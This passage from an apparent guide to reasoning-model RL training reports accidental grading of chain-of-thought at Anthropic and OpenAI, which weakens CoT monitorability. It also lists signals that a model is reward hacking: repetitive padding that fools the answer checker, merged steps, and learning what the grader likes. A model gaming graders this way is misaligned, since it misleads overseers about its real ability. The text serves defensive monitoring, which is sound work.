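Developers have also graded private reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that about 8% of reasoning traces were exposed to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces. The post argues that the Mythos exposure significantly reduces confidence that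 the model's reasoning can be monitored.

OpenAI found similar mistakes after building a system to detect them. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, AI graders could see private reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this damaged its ability to monitor the models.

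These incidents show that a written policy isn't enough. The training code should remove private reasoning before it sends a response to any grader. A team can test this by putting a distinctive phrase in the private reasoning of a sample response and searching for it in the text each grader receives.

### What to monitor during training

A rising reward can't distinguish better reasoning from a successful exploit. The table lists measures that can.

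| Measure | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | The checker starts to accept very long, repetitive responses | Repetition that earns reward |
| Step count | A steady rise, or a fall toward one | Padding, or steps merged to avoid penalties |
| Accuracy on separate problems | It falls while the reasoning mark rises | The model is exploiting the mark |
| False-positive rate in a human-marked sample | It rises between checkpoints | More right answers rest on invalid reasoning |
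| Rubric score minus expert mark | The gap widens | The model has learned what the grader likes |

Length should be tracked separately for responses marked right and wrong. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the reasoning score. Wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones for hundreds of updates without causing a collapse. At update 361, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses, and by update 365 rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving repetitive responses no reward didn't help much, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the automatic test couldn't detect.

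People can't mark samples fast enough to catch a collapse that takes four updates. Length, repetition and step count therefore need automatic checks at every update, with a rule for when to pause the run. Frequent checkpoints (saved copies of the model) limit how much work is lost.

Comparing the process reward with the outcome reward can also show when to reduce the weight on reasoning. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* uses a schedule for phasing out the process reward that was chosen after the two reward curves diverged. On one type of video-editing task, training with this schedule improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

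Detecting slower changes in the quality of reasoning requires human marks. At each major checkpoint, experts can mark a random sample of right answers without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If the false-positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%, comparing 100 answers from each checkpoint gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing 200 from each raises the chance to about 80%.

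Experts should also mark a random sample of all responses with the same rubric as the AI grader. If the AI grader's average rises from 0.60 to 0.85 while the experts' rises only from 0.55 to 0.60, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.25, and most of the apparent improvement is not real. A uniform gap does little harm in GRPO, so it is worth checking whether the gap is larger for the highest-scoring responses, which training strengthens most.

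If the gap widens, the team can repeat Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test on current responses to see how much of the gap comes from style. The team can then return to a checkpoint from before the gap widened and revise the rubric, or retrain the reward model on the newly marked responses, before continuing training.
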